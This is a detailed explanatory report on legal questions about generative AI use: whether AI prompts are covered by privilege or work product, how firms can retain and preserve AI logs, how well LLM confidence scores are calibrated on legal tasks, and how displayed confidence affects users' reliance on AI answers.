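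The work product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy. The documents may have affected that strategy later, but Rakoff did not think that was enough.

He also suggested that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have resembled a skilled professional working as the lawyer's agent, such as an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's books. Privilege can cover communications with such an agent. But this was a tentative remark about facts that were not before him. A lawyer's instruction also would not change Anthropic's privacy policy, so a client who followed one on a consumer account might still fail the confidentiality test.

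The associate is in a much better position than Heppner, because she is a lawyer and used her firm's own tool for a client. But if the client had worked out his note with a consumer chatbot before he contacted the firm, Rakoff's reasoning would leave those chats unprotected, even though he sent the note itself to a lawyer.

### Warner v. Gilbarco

Rakoff announced his decision in court on 10 February 2026 and explained it in writing a week later. Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* points out that a federal court in Michigan reached the opposite result on the same day.

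Sohyon Warner, representing herself, sued Gilbarco for employment discrimination. Gilbarco demanded everything concerning her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, Warner answered that she had used ChatGPT only to help draft text, and that her opponents could not obtain her thoughts through discovery.

Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti agreed with her. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* quotes his view that AI programs "are tools, not persons", so typing into one does not disclose work product to an adversary. He thought a contrary ruling would destroy work-product protection in almost every modern drafting environment. Favro's *Protecting Privilege and Work Product in Discovery After Heppner and Warner* reports that Patti also refused the request because he found it late, irrelevant and out of proportion to the needs of the case.

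Perkins Coie considers the two decisions consistent, and the facts explain much of the difference between them. Heppner had lawyers but acted without them, whereas Warner was in effect her own lawyer, so even a rule that protects only a lawyer's thinking could cover hers. Rakoff discussed confidentiality when he applied attorney-client privilege, while Patti was deciding whether Warner had lost work product protection, and disclosure to an outsider is not enough on its own to lose it.

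But the judges also disagree about the law. The federal rule for civil cases covers material prepared "by or for" a party, and its text doesn't require a lawyer to be involved. Rakoff, in a criminal case, expressly declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card*, a civil decision from his own court that protected a party's material without requiring a lawyer's direction. He also rejected the comparison between Claude and ordinary software, and Patti relied on a similar comparison. A client who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot on his own in a civil case could therefore win before one judge and lose before another.

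### Litigants' prompts since *Heppner*

Most of the later rulings favour the person who used the AI tool. In March, a federal court in Colorado held in *Morgan v. V2X* that people can reasonably expect some privacy when they use these tools, even though they know a company is storing what they type. *AI Privilege*, Charlotin's compilation of rulings on this question, lists *Tym v. Cerno*, an April decision from New Mexico. The court followed *Morgan* and held that the work product doctrine may protect a self-represented plaintiff's exchanges with ChatGPT and Claude.

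A New York court took the same approach in *Assini v Hayward* (2026), a business dispute in Nassau County. The plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and outputs that John Recchio, who was representing himself, had used to prepare his court papers. Justice Rhonda Fischer found *Morgan* persuasive and quashed the subpoena, but she warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation.

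The protection in *Assini* is conditional. New York's rule covers material prepared "solely in anticipation of litigation", and an opponent can overcome it by showing substantial need and undue hardship. Fischer did not separately discuss how Recchio's prompts met the "solely" requirement, which could cause trouble for someone who uses one long chat for a lawsuit, a tax return and a letter to the bank. Lebovits (2026), in *AI and the Courts*, stresses that Fischer did not create a general attorney-client privilege for prompts.

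*Morgan*, *Tym* and *Assini* all involved people without lawyers. *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, decided the day before *Assini*, was a dispute between two companies. In that case, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court held that a litigant's ChatGPT conversations were work product. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Texas and New York decisions as a break with *Heppner*.

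The Texas ruling did not protect everything. As Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) explains, Dorfman ordered the plaintiff to disclose which of the case's discovery materials it had shared with ChatGPT, including any under a protective order, which restricts who may see confidential material the parties exchange. He also examined the chats in private and ordered the plaintiff to produce some pages that were not work product. So even if the associate's firm can withhold its prompts, it may have to disclose that it uploaded the other side's confidential documents.

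These decisions are few, and none of them binds courts across the country. In May, Charlotin's *AI Discovery* contained eight rulings.

### Prompts written by lawyers and experts

The leading decision on lawyers' own prompts, *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), predates *Heppner*. Authors sued OpenAI, alleging that it had trained ChatGPT on their books. Before filing, their lawyers tested whether ChatGPT could reproduce or summarize the books. OpenAI wanted the prompts and account settings from these tests, including the tests in which ChatGPT had failed. According to Lawler, Hamilton and Niemczura (2025), in *It's time to address preservation of generative AI prompts and outputs*, a magistrate judge ordered the plaintiffs to hand these over, but the district judge reversed most of that order because the prompts reflected the lawyers' thinking. The plaintiffs still had to produce the prompts and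 settings behind the examples in their complaint.

In a second California case, *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), the court agreed that lawyers' prompts and the resulting outputs are work product, as Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) reports. The protection may still have gaps. In *United States v. Zhuo*, an April 2026 criminal case in northern New York listed by Charlotin, the court suggested that privilege did not cover legal advice associated with a lawyer's use of AI.

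*Tremblay* helps the associate. Her client plans to sue, so her request and the draft are probably work product, and her choice of question reveals how she sees the case. The later searches and edits reveal even more. But a lawyer who uses part of a log as evidence may lose protection for that part, as the plaintiffs in *Tremblay* did when they put their test results in the complaint. If a judge asked about *Brook* and the firm produced the entry for her search, the other side could argue that fairness requires disclosing the neighbouring entries too. The firm should therefore decide what it is willing to disclose before it quotes any of the log.

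Experts have less protection. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) reports that a court treated the prompts of an expert, Dr. Oreskes, as part of the methodology she had to disclose. The side relying on her had said it had nothing more to produce, but its opponents had reason to doubt this because her research assistant had mentioned prompts in an earlier declaration. A surveyor who writes an expert report with AI should assume that the other side may read the prompts.

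A log can also help establish protection. Favro, writing for a company that sells discovery services, advises lawyers to record how they supervise AI document review. The same advice applies to the memorandum. An entry showing that the partner requested it for an expected lawsuit would supply the link to a lawyer that Heppner lacked.

#### When the client wants the log

The protections above help mainly against outsiders. If *Dunn* defeats the client's claim and the client sues the firm for bad advice, the firm can't use his own privilege to withhold the log. Clients also generally have a right to much of their file, although American states differ on internal working papers. The log could then show him that the tool had found *Dunn* and discarded it.

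That would be embarrassing, but deleting the log would protect the firm less than it might expect, because the client can prove the mistakes from the approved memorandum. The log would mainly add details of how they happened. It would also contain the firm's best evidence that the associate had caught *Brook*.

### The prompts of New York's judges

New York's judges and court staff have less reason to regard their prompts as private. Williams writes that the court system keeps prompts as institutional records, subject to audit and disclosure. He cites Lebovits, a New York judge, who is more cautious. The courts' preferred tool is the business version of Copilot Chat, and Lebovits cites Microsoft's statement that it logs and retains that version's prompts and responses and makes them available for audits and legal discovery. He infers that court administrators may retrieve them for purposes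 such as discipline or litigation, and advises judges to treat prompts "as institutional records, not private notes".

This advice is based on how the product works, not on a published retention rule. The *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), by the court system's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, summarizes the internal AI policy, which covers approved tools, training and review of outputs. The summary gives no period for keeping prompts. The committee writes that Copilot Chat carries virtually no risk of leaking information to the public, but Lebovits notes that this is not a promise that only the user can see the information.

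A law firm that buys the same kind of business account may have the same logs, and its administrators may be able to read them, so the associate shouldn't treat her prompts as private either. But her prompts concern a client, who controls the privilege and to whom the firm owes confidentiality, so the firm can't release them simply because its own policy calls them institutional records. In the judge's case, the fact that court administrators can retrieve the prompts doesn't mean the parties can read them.

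### When deletion has to stop

Lawler and colleagues warn that prompts and outputs may be unique information that an organization must preserve. They advise lawyers to find out where each tool stores its data before anyone starts using it. A meeting assistant, for instance, may create a full transcript before it writes a summary, and may store the two files in different places. A hold notice that mentions only "emails and documents" might not cover either file.

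They also recommend that people review and verify AI output before preserving it, to keep invented facts out of the organization's records. This makes sense for routine business records but is dangerous once a hold applies. The firm can't remove *Brook* from version 1 of the memorandum before storing it, because the uncorrected draft is the evidence.

Two possible lawsuits matter for the memorandum. The client already plans to bring the first, so he must keep evidence about his claim, including any chatbot conversations about when he discovered the loss. The second is a claim by the client against the firm. The firm must keep evidence for that one once it has good reason to expect it, which may be before he complains.

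Suppose the firm deletes AI logs after 90 days, so the entries from 3 November are due for deletion on 1 February. If the partner discovers *Dunn* on 20 January and realizes the advice was wrong, she should stop the deletion at once. If nobody notices the mistake until March, the log will already be gone, but the firm can explain that it followed its ordinary schedule. Under the federal rules, courts impose the harshest penalties for lost electronic evidence, such as telling a jury to assume it was unfavourable, only on parties who intended to deprive their opponent of it.

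### Three retention policies

The firm has three main options, which differ in what they would leave of the memorandum's history.

| Policy | What remains of the memorandum | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | The request, client's note, search results, sources, both versions, source checks and approval | The firm can explain both *Brook* and *Dunn* | A large store of confidential material that grows with every request |
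| Keep the approved version and checking notes | Version 2, with a note that the associate read *Adams* and could not find *Brook* | A short record of the review, with much less client data | No proof that *Brook* came from the tool or that the search found *Dunn* |
| Delete on a schedule | Everything for 90 days, then nothing unless a hold applies | Old data does not pile up | The evidence may disappear before anyone complains |

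The second policy looks like a sensible compromise, but it relies on the associate to write complete and accurate notes. She may forget to mention that she never opened *Carver*, whereas a full log would have no entry for it. The policy also doesn't exempt the firm from a hold. Once the firm expects a dispute, it has to keep any other relevant records that still exist, even those it would normally discard.

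A 90-day retention schedule is very short for legal advice, because a client generally has three years to sue a lawyer for malpractice in New York and six years to sue for negligence in England. Regulators may also set minimum retention periods. For trivial uses, such as asking a tool to shorten an email about a meeting, 90 days may be plenty.

Client confidentiality is a reason not to keep everything. As Lebovits explains, New York lawyers must make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized access to client information, and entering it into a public AI tool might breach that duty even if no court finds that the client lost privilege. A central log of every prompt would also attract thieves. A firm can reduce this risk by storing each log with the client's file and letting only people who work on the matter open it.

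In Europe, data protection law also limits how long the record can be kept. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has retained in its own version, an organization may keep data about identifiable people only as long as it needs the data for its purpose, but the regulation sets no number of years. Defending a possible negligence claim is a good reason to keep the memorandum's log for several years, and the right to have data erased has an exception for legal claims. Keeping every prompt forever in case one turns out to be useful is harder to justify. The client's note may also name relatives or employees who never hired the firm and don't know that it has their data.

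#### The vendor's copy

Even if a firm deletes its log, the software vendor may still have a copy. The plaintiffs in *Assini* sent their subpoena to OpenAI, not to Recchio. In *Peck v. Chung* (2026), a medical case in New York Supreme Court, New York County, the plaintiffs asked the court to order a nonparty records company to generate a complete, unmodified audit trail of a doctor's notes.

Vendors can also receive very large demands for records in their own lawsuits. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes a court upholding an order that OpenAI produce 20 million ChatGPT logs. The court considered that the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, that OpenAI would remove identifying details and that a protective order was in place. But a client with an unusual dispute may still be identifiable after names are removed.

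A vendor may also delete records too soon. A firm that promises to keep everything will break that promise if its vendor erases prompts after 30 days and nobody exports them first. A hold notice sent only to the firm's staff won't stop the deletion. The contract should state how long the vendor keeps prompts and outputs, whether it trains on them, how the firm can export them, and how quickly the vendor will suspend deletion when the firm asks.

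For advice as important as the memorandum, it is probably best to keep the full log in the client's file and delete it with the rest of the file, unless a legal hold applies. The firm already has to protect that file and decide how long to keep it. For routine work that the firm could easily redo, the approved version and checking notes are enough.

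## Does a model's stated confidence match its accuracy on legal questions?

The memorandum's log entry for the draft ends with "No warnings on screen". Suppose the tool's next version prints "90% confident" below the conclusion that the client can sue. The firm could keep that figure in the client's file for years, but it would help the associate only if she knew what the tool measured and how often answers with that score are right.

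### Where the figure comes from

A tool can calculate a confidence score from the probabilities of the words the model wrote, ask the model to state one, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

#### Word probabilities

A language model picks each word or piece of a word (a token) from several likely options. Software can turn the probabilities of the tokens it picked into a score for the finished text:

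1. Look up the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote.
2. Multiply these to get the probability of the whole text.
3. Correct for length, for example by taking an average per token.

The correction matters because any long text is improbable as a whole. If each of a memorandum's 2,000 tokens has a probability of 99%, the probability of the whole memorandum is about two in a billion.

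The score measures how predictable the wording was, and predictable wording can misstate the law. If the legislature recently cut a time limit from three years to two, but most of the opinions in the model's training data still mention three years, "three" is the likely next word even though it is wrong. An invented citation can also score well because it follows a standard format. Its exact digits may have low probabilities, which would be a useful warning, but an average over four pages would hide it.

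True statements can also get low confidence scores. If the model is equally likely to write "out of time", "time-barred" or "too late", each phrase gets about a third of the probability, even though all three express the same legal conclusion. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) makes the general point that token-level measures can't distinguish a change of phrasing from a difference in meaning.

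The problem mostly disappears when the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice question, because there is only one way to phrase it. A new type of product, the decision model, works only on closed questions like this. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), the company TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026. A decision model returns a probability for each option and writes no text, so it could estimate whether a particular opinion supports a particular sentence but could not write the memorandum.

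#### Stated confidence

The simplest way for a tool to get a model's confidence is to add an instruction such as "give your confidence from 0 to 100" to the request. The model then writes a number after its answer. This works even when the model's maker doesn't reveal token probabilities, and the number can refer to the legal conclusion rather than its wording.

When a model states its confidence as "95%", that number is itself generated text, and the model hasn't necessarily calculated it. Unless the vendor has added a separate check, nothing in the process compares the answer with a source or with the model's record on similar questions.

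#### Agreement among repeated answers

The third method treats consistency as a sign of knowledge. Suppose the tool prompts the model ten times with the question of how long the client had to sue. It then groups the answers by meaning, so "three years" and "thirty-six months" count as the same answer. *Calibrating Uncertainty Quantification of Multi-Modal LLMs using Grounding* (2025) describes a common test for this, in which a second model checks whether two answers imply each other. "Three years from discovery" and "three years" count as different answers, because the first implies the second but not the reverse.

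Suppose seven answers say three years, two say six years and one says two years. The tool could simply report 70% agreement. Many researchers use semantic entropy instead, which also reflects how the other answers are spread:

semantic entropy = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

If all ten answers agreed, the result would be 0. If all ten differed, it would be about 2.30. (This simple version uses each group's share of the answers as its probability. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) uses a version that also draws on the token probabilities.)

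This method might well catch *Brook*, the invented case, because a model with no real case to draw on may invent a different name in each run. The method is much less likely to catch the false account of *Carver*. All ten runs would receive the same short summary of that case, and if the summary is misleading, the model may misread it the same way every time.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the associate asks a tool ten legal questions, and it states 90% confidence in every answer. She checks all ten and finds that seven are right. The tool's accuracy is 70%, so it was overconfident by 20 percentage points. This gap between average confidence and accuracy is the calibration error.

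When confidence scores vary, researchers calculate the expected calibration error by sorting the answers into groups, such as those with 80% to 90% confidence and those with 90% to 100%. They find the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each group, then average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers.

The score can help her find the three wrong answers only if it has discrimination, which means that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Calibration error does not measure this. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer outscores every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

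Here are three tools that each get the same seven answers right:

| Tool | Confidence in the seven right answers | Confidence in the three wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 20 points | 0.5 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 95% | 85% | 29 points | 1 |

Tool A is the one in the example. Tool B is perfectly calibrated, but the associate still has to check all ten answers because they all have the same score. Tool C has the worst calibration error, since it was 85% confident in three answers that were all wrong. Yet it is the most useful if the associate has little time, because she can check everything below 90% and find every error. To do this, she must know that 90% is the right cutoff, which she can learn only from earlier answers that somebody has checked.

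Ten answers are too few to judge whether a tool's confidence matches its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated tool that gives ten answers at 90% confidence would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

Tests outside law mostly find overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some unanswerable, and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. A firm that chooses a tool for its accuracy therefore can't assume that the tool's confidence scores are also the most reliable.

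An older experiment, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested five models, up to OpenAI's o1, on yes-or-no questions that required reasoning. The models were poorly calibrated, with confidence scores far too high. Their average confidence was very similar even though their accuracy differed a great deal, so comparing scores between models would have been useless. Within each model, however, the scores showed some discrimination. Answers with higher confidence were more often right, so the scores could still help a reviewer decide which answers to check first.

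### An audit of 60 Indian contract problems

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave 60 short legal scenarios to three consumer systems in the first quarter of 2026. The systems were ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Meta AI inside WhatsApp, and the free version of Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers. Most of the scenarios used the facts of well-known cases with the names and dates removed. Each system had to give a verdict, the supporting statute and its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10.

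The study's main measure is the high-confidence error rate, the share of all 60 cases in which the verdict was wrong and the confidence was 9 or 10.

| System | Right | Wrong | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | High-confidence error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 9.4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 8.8 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 9.1 |

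All 19 of Meta AI's errors came with high confidence; its rate of 31.7% is a share of all its answers, not just the wrong ones. A user who checked only the answers with confidence of 8 or less would have found none of Meta AI's errors, 5 of Perplexity's 14 and 3 of ChatGPT's 7. Comparing the systems by their confidence scores would also have misled the user, since Meta AI was less accurate than Perplexity but more confident on average.

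The last ten scenarios mostly concern the Specific Relief (Amendment) Act 2018, which made it easier to get a court order enforcing a contract. Accuracy on these was 70% for ChatGPT, 60% for Perplexity and 50% for Meta AI, compared with 92%, 80% and 72% on the other fifty. In one scenario, a buyer hired someone else to complete a transaction without first notifying the seller who had broken the contract. The amended law requires at least 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity made up a seven-day period.

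John and colleagues suspect that the large number of older judgments makes the models more likely to state the law as it used to be. The audit is weak evidence for this, although the explanation is plausible and matches the danger with word probabilities described above. Each of the three systems got only one more answer right on the ten scenarios about damages and contract terms, where the law is mostly old and settled, than on the group about amended law. That group also contains a few questions that do not depend on the amendment. The researchers acknowledge that they could not see inside the systems to find the cause.

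John and colleagues instructed each system to act as the equivalent of a judge of India's Supreme Court and to give "a definitive verdict". They accept that this may have inflated the confidence scores, and they do not present their measure as a formal estimate of calibration. The instruction was especially unsuitable for one scenario about whether the 2018 amendment applies to older contracts. India's Supreme Court had ruled on this in 2022 but recalled the ruling in 2024, so the right answer was that the law is unsettled. Meta AI made a serious error by treating the question as settled, with a confidence of 10, although it had been instructed to give a definitive answer.

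Sixty cases also leave a wide margin of error. If the scenarios were a random sample of similar problems, Meta AI's true rate of high-confidence errors could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 44%, and ChatGPT's from 3% to 16%. The audit is a good reason not to trust a confidence rating of 9 out of 10 from a consumer chatbot, but a law firm can't use it to predict how its own tool will perform.

### Confidence when the right answer is missing

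Demir's test, published in October 2026, is much larger. It uses CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions from American court opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites a case, with the court's description of the ruling removed, and the model has to choose the right description from five. Demir replaced the right description in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions with a similar one from another case, and added a sixth option, "none of these". This is close to what happens when the associate's tool needs an authority and has only something similar.

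Six language models chose a wrong ruling in 38% to 86% of the questions where "none" was correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the six, did worst. Four decision models chose a wrong ruling in 30% to 61% of these questions. Jev, the most cautious of the four, also answered "none" in 26% of the questions where the right ruling was among the options.

Demir did not collect confidence scores in the main test, but a 1,000-question pilot asked GPT-6 Luna to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. When no ruling was right but the model chose one anyway, its average confidence was 91%. Its expected calibration error was 29 points, compared with 7 and 8 points for two decision models on the same questions.

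Even so, GPT-6 Luna's scores had some value. When Demir treated every answer below 90% confidence as "none", the number of wrong choices fell to about the level achievable with a decision model's warnings. The model therefore looked a little like Tool C, in that its scores were badly inflated but still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. A firm would need a set of checked answers to find that threshold, and an associate who took a score of "91%" at face value would be misled.

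Training can greatly improve calibration without making a model reliable. Demir trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate Jev's probabilities on 10,000 questions. Its calibration error fell from 50 points to 2.5, but it was still right only 64% of the time and chose a ruling anyway on 31% of the questions where none was right. Low calibration error means a model's stated confidence roughly matches its accuracy on average, so a model that is often wrong can still have it.

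Multiple choice is also easier to score than drafting, but it supplies written options, including "none of these", that a lawyer wouldn't have. Demir tested one way of removing an authority, but a real authority can be unusable for other reasons, such as having been overruled by a later decision.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, show how badly the agreement method can fail. They tested models on rules with several layers of exceptions, which are common in statutes and insurance policies. One set used an invented law on spacecraft crews:

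- A pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence.
- Pilots aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital.
- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless of age or mission.

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore meets the flight requirement. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this applicant every time. It got 7 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios wrong. The researchers ran each of those seven ten more times, with some randomness so the answers could vary, and it was wrong in all 70 runs. A tool that measured agreement between runs would have reported complete certainty for all seven errors.

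The researchers didn't ask for confidence scores, so the study doesn't measure stated confidence, despite its title. They also sell a rules engine that competes with the models they tested, but they published their scenarios and withdrew an earlier finding about GPT-5.4 when they could not reproduce it.

They also reported that most of the failures had disappeared by April. Claude Opus 4.6 got only one of the 68 scenarios wrong that month, although the model's name and the test were unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, went from six errors to eight. A vendor that measured its calibration in March could therefore have been displaying outdated scores by April. This is another reason for a firm to log the most precise model identifier it can get.

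Sun and colleagues found similar stability on their general questions. When they repeated the test five times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, fewer than 2% of the answers changed each time, even though GPT-4o was right only about two-thirds of the time.

Agreement between different models may be more informative, because they don't always make the same mistakes. In Demir's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong ruling in 18.4% of questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model from Perplexity chose the same option, this fell to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person even though the right ruling was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Different models can still make the same mistake. In one of Demir's examples, all six language models chose the same wrong ruling, and in a later insurance scenario by Simpson and colleagues, three of the four model set-ups gave the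 same wrong answer.

### How often legal research tools are wrong

A firm with no reliable confidence score for each answer might use the tool's overall error rate instead. If a tool gets one answer in five wrong, an associate could start from 80% confidence and adjust for the difficulty of the question. However, the best-known error rates are from 2024, and they include other errors besides invented cases.

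Dahl and colleagues tested general models on questions about American federal cases. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put the average error rates in that test at 58% to 82%, while *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2. The models answered from memory, without a legal database, so these results are weak evidence of how a tool that searches one would perform.

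Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, whose marketing had promised to avoid or eliminate hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, either refusing to answer or citing nothing for its main claims.

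In this study, an answer was a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that LexisNexis used, because its link worked. Under the study's definition, the false account of *Carver* would count as a hallucination, and so would *Brook*. Omitting *Dunn* would not count by itself, but a false conclusion resulting from the omission would.

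The questions were also harder than those in typical legal work. About a third concerned differences between courts or recent changes in the law, and a tenth contained a false assumption to test whether the tool would correct it. A firm that asks easier questions might see fewer errors.

These rates describe the products as of spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) still cites the lower end of the range, about one answer in six, and Demir cites the full range. These figures can't be taken as error rates for current products.

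More recent accounts show that the same kind of error has continued, but not how often it occurs. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender said the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cited cases that did not support the stated principle, for instance about whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity. Demir mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which someone admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

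*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found, according to Demir, that the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. A firm therefore can't assume that a newer model's error rate will be no higher than an older model's.

Some vendors publish newer figures for narrower tasks. Simpson and colleagues report that their own engine answered 900 of 949 questions correctly, an error rate of about 5%, on nine tasks from LegalBench, a public set of legal tests. These were classification questions, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay, and the engine did not have to find the law or write anything, so the 5% is not comparable with the 17% from open research questions.

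Even a current error rate would be only an average. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that AI systems still perform unevenly across areas of law. A tool that is right 90% of the time overall could be right 98% of the time on contract law and 60% on limitation periods, so the overall figure would overstate its reliability for the associate's question about limitation periods.

### One score for a whole memorandum

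Even a perfectly calibrated tool could not give the memorandum a meaningful score until somebody decided what the score refers to. "90% confident" could mean that:

- the conclusion is probably right;
- about 90% of the statements are right;
- there is a 90% chance that the memorandum contains no error at all.

The chance that any one claim in a memorandum is right can be very different from the chance that all of them are. Suppose the memorandum makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. On average, 19 claims would be right, but the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The vendor could defend displaying either 95% or 36%, but neither is the probability that the client can sue.

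An average also hides where the errors are. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every mention of a statute or precedent in AI-written essays and classed 66.9% of the mentions of precedents as hallucinated, but only 14.8% of the mentions of statutes.

Some claims also matter much more than others. A wrong page number for *Adams* in the memorandum may annoy the partner, but a wrong date for the start of the time limit may cause the client to lose his claim or waste money on it. The partner can learn little about the risk of sending the advice from a score that counts each mistake as one error in 20.

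A score for each claim would help with some of this, as long as the tool scores whether *Carver* exists separately from whether its ruling is described correctly.

### Contested law and missing knowledge

A low confidence score may mean that the model lacks information, or that the law itself is unsettled. If the model doesn't have the statute, the associate can look it up and resolve the doubt. If two appeal courts disagree about when the time limit starts, looking it up will confirm the doubt, and she needs to tell the client about the disagreement and the risk.

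*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) similarly separates uncertainty that comes from the model's own knowledge and reasoning from uncertainty that comes from an ambiguous question. It also notes that semantic entropy can be high because a question has several valid answers. If five of ten sampled answers say that the limitation period starts at the event and five say that it starts at discovery, the entropy score is the same whether the model is guessing or the answers reflect a real split between courts.

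Magesh and colleagues note that many legal questions have no single clear answer, and that there may be no document that settles a new one. A vendor can't easily measure its model's calibration on such questions, because someone has to mark each answer right or wrong. The vendor could wait for a higher court to decide, but the decision would not show that the losing argument had been a mistake when the lawyer made it.

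Wording a claim better can avoid some of the confusion. If the courts are split on when the limitation period starts, "The client can sue" might deserve 50% confidence, while "The courts disagree about when the limitation period starts" might deserve 95%, because a lawyer can check it against the decisions on each side. The client learns more from the second statement, even though it doesn't settle whether he can sue.

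### The authority that is not in the text

Scoring the sentences in the draft cannot reveal that *Dunn* is missing. Suppose the associate removes *Brook*, corrects the account of *Carver* and has a perfect tool score every remaining sentence. Each could correctly receive 99%, because the memorandum would now describe *Adams* and *Carver* accurately. The conclusion that the client can sue could still be wrong, because *Dunn* binds the court and the memorandum does not mention it.

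The search gave the model only six sources, and *Dunn* was not among them. The confidence score for the conclusion could in principle be lower if the model recalled *Dunn* from its training. Asking ten times would not help if every run used the same six sources, because the runs would probably agree and the tool would report high confidence in a conclusion based on an incomplete search.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats omissions and unsupported claims as separate things to show a reviewer. Software can at least compare a summary with the complete deposition. Legal research has no equivalent document, so a research tool would have to estimate how likely its search was to find every controlling decision. The vendor could calibrate that estimate only with the same costly independent research that a firm needs to measure omissions.

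## How does showing confidence change what users do?

Even a well-calibrated score is useful only if it changes what the associate does next. If "60% confident" appears beside the false account of *Carver*, she might read the opinion. She might also treat the score as a substitute for her own check and move on. Researchers study this choice by giving people AI answers, some of them wrong, and recording what they do with each one.

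### How the experiments work

Most of the experiments follow the same plan. Participants receive a question they probably can't answer alone and an AI answer the researchers prepared in advance. The researchers pick the questions so that a fixed share of the AI answers, often half, is wrong. They randomly choose who sees a confidence signal, and then every participant gives a final answer. If the groups' behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the signal probably caused the difference.

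The results depend on the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept. A signal that simply makes people more cautious lowers both. Suppose some reviewers assess 100 outputs from a tool that is right 80% of the time, first without a signal and then with one:

| | Without the signal | With the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
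| Wrong outputs accepted | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 6 = 78 | 56 + 12 = 68 |

Overreliance has fallen from 70% to 40%, but underreliance has risen from 10% to 30%, and the reviewers make ten more wrong decisions than before. A vendor could still truthfully advertise the fall in overreliance. A firm might want the signal despite the extra errors, because accepting an invented citation may lead to a fine, while rejecting a sound one may lead to ten minutes of needless research.

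If the tool is right only half the time, and reviewers accept right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before, they make 45 + 15 = 60 correct decisions without the signal and 35 + 30 = 65 with it, so the same signal now looks helpful. Several of the experiments below use an AI that is wrong 40% or 50% of the time, which favours anything that makes people more suspicious.

Many studies report agreement, which is the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that match the participant's final answer. In the example with 80 right outputs, agreement falls from 86% to 64%, but readers can't tell from that drop alone whether the signal helped. Agreement also exaggerates reliance, because people sometimes reach the AI's answer without its help. In one experiment, people who never saw the AI's answers still matched them 58% of the time.

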